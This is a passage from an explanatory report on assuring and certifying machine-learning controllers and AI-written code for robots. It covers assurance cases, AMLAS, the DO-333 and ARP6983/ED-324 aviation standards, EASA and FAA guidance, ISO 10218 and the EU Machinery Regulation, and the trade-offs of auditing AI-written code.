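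This distinction influenced FORGE's design. If a generator turned a RoboChart model into the program that runs on the robot, the generator would need qualification. FORGE's scripts only produce evidence about the program, but they too would need qualification before anyone used their results for certification.

### Changes that end a claim

A proof about a controller's weights doesn't cover the new weights that retraining produces. Similarly, a proof about code written by a language model doesn't cover code the model regenerates, even from the same prompt. Other changes don't alter the controller but can invalidate an assumption the proof relies on. For example, new tyres can change the braking distance, and a new building may have glass walls that the lidar doesn't detect.

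Some changes require only a partial new audit. Under EASA's approach, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers who change the computer on which a network runs must analyse which earlier results still hold. By the same approach, new tyres on the braking robot require new brake tests, but the proof can stay if those tests still show braking of at least 2 m/s² within 0.2 s.

### Assurance cases

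An assurance case, the structured argument mentioned earlier, is a good place to keep all this evidence. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. For the braking robot, the top claim could be that it doesn't hit stationary obstacles in a particular warehouse. Four smaller claims support it:

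- In the model, the robot always stops in time. The evidence is the proof, along with the results of breaking the controller.
- The brakes deliver 2 m/s² within 0.2 s on every floor in the warehouse. The evidence is a set of brake tests on wet and dry floors.
- The sensor measures the distance to every obstacle correctly. The evidence is a set of trials with thin, dark and reflective objects.
- The robot runs the verified program at no more than 1 m/s. The evidence is a matching hash and speed logs.

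The proof supports only the first of these. If a wet floor invalidates the second, the top claim fails too.

Abeywickrama and colleagues, who modelled the radiation guard, cite a survey that found maintenance of such cases to be mostly manual, costly and error-prone. Their software regenerates part of the argument whenever a PRISM formula or its result changes, but people have to link the FDR4 results by hand. They also propose that after each change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use cost estimates made in advance to decide which evidence to renew first. The software doesn't check whether a formula states its requirement correctly, so a mistake like the one in their printed formula about critical radiation would carry over into the regenerated argument.

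AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps engineers build an assurance case for a component that uses machine learning. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and its surroundings.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Collect data that suits those requirements.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it by testing, formal methods or both.
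6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

Each stage adds a part of the argument and the evidence for it. If a network estimated the braking robot's distance to obstacles, the second stage might produce the requirement that the network never overestimate this distance by 5 cm or more. The data from the third stage would then have to include examples of the glass walls and dark objects that the robot will meet. A formal proof would be added at the fifth stage, so it couldn't make up for missing data or a wrong requirement.

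### Aviation standards

DO-333, the 2011 supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lets developers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. Developers who do this must show that the formal statements represent the requirements correctly, that the method is sound and that the assumptions are justified, much as in steps 2, 3 and 5 of the audit. They must still run tests on the target computer.

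These documents rely on engineers being able to trace code to requirements, which doesn't work for a network's weights. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The two bodies' presentation that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

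The first issue will cover only networks trained before use, and only those trained by supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers (Pai, 2023, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*). The ACAS Xu prototypes learned this way from lookup tables. The racing car's networks learned by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on that method for June 2027.

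EASA's current guidance has similar limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only supervised learning, and no machine-learning components at the two most critical assurance levels. It also wants measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data. The guidance is a concept paper, and binding rules are still in preparation. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

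The FAA, the US aviation regulator, started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose it as a trial because an error would have minor consequences, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable. Because pilots can ignore the network's advice, the agreement doesn't settle what evidence would be needed for a network that steers an aircraft.

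### Rules for robots and machinery

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition replaced the one from 2011 and is more explicit about how reliable individual safety functions, such as a protective stop, must be. A proof that the stop logic is correct would be part of the evidence that the stop is reliable enough. The manufacturer would also have to deal with hardware faults, such as a broken wire or a stuck relay.

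EU machinery law changes on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, starts to apply. It doesn't cover most aircraft or research machines for temporary laboratory use, and the laboratory exemption probably excludes the racing car.

Its requirements for control systems specify results, for example that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and don't require formal proofs. Van der Zwaan (2026), who works for the tool vendor Solid Sands, argues that manufacturers will now have to qualify their software tools. The control-system requirements don't mention compilers or provers, but a manufacturer that relies on a proof may well have to justify the tools the proof depends on.

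Other provisions would make an audit easier. A machine must be able to show at any time which safety-related software it is running, and it must record changes to that software. The auditor needs this information for the first and last steps.

The strictest rules concern safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The European Parliament's summary lists them among six categories of product that need third-party assessment. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that the requirement also applies to machines with such a safety system built in. The rule could therefore cover a learned safety guard, but probably not a conventional guard around a learned controller.

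The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a guard that keeps learning in use, but it's less clear whether it covers a network whose weights are fixed before sale. The Law Society takes the term to include AI-based safety systems in general, so a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that fixed weights are exempt.

For self-evolving machines, the regulation also forbids "actions beyond its defined task and movement space", which is a closed-loop property.

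The legal test for a modified machine differs from the audit's. A "substantial modification" must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Planned retraining wouldn't meet this definition, but a proof about the old weights still wouldn't cover the retrained controller.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 removes machinery from the direct scope of the EU AI Act's technical rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

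### Whether the audit costs more than the code saves

People often object that this work cancels out the benefit of AI-written code. FORGE's tools took 4 to 15 minutes per run for the governor, excluding the time Claude spent writing the code. An engineer will need days or weeks to compare 51 requirements with their specifications, test the brakes and trace the translation.

The objection often counts audit time for AI-written code but not for human-written code. Suppose a controller takes ten days to write by hand and one day with AI, and either version takes 15 days to audit. The totals are 25 and 16 days, so AI saves nine days. The saving disappears only if the AI-written code takes at least nine days longer to audit, which could happen if the code is hard to read or if the AI system also wrote the specifications.

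Frequent regeneration is a bigger problem, because every new version needs new checks. Many of these can run automatically, including the hashes, the proof, the planted faults and the comparison on recorded inputs. Reading the specifications is harder to automate, but people need to do it only once if the specifications don't depend on the code. FORGE's contracts do depend on the code, so someone would have to reread them after every regeneration. Specifications written by hand take longer at first but save time with each new version. A guard has the same advantage, because its proof can remain valid while the main controller changes.

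A full audit may not be worth the effort for a toy or a demonstration robot. In that case, the developer can leave out the word "verified" and report the test results, for example that the robot completed 200 runs on a dry floor without a collision.
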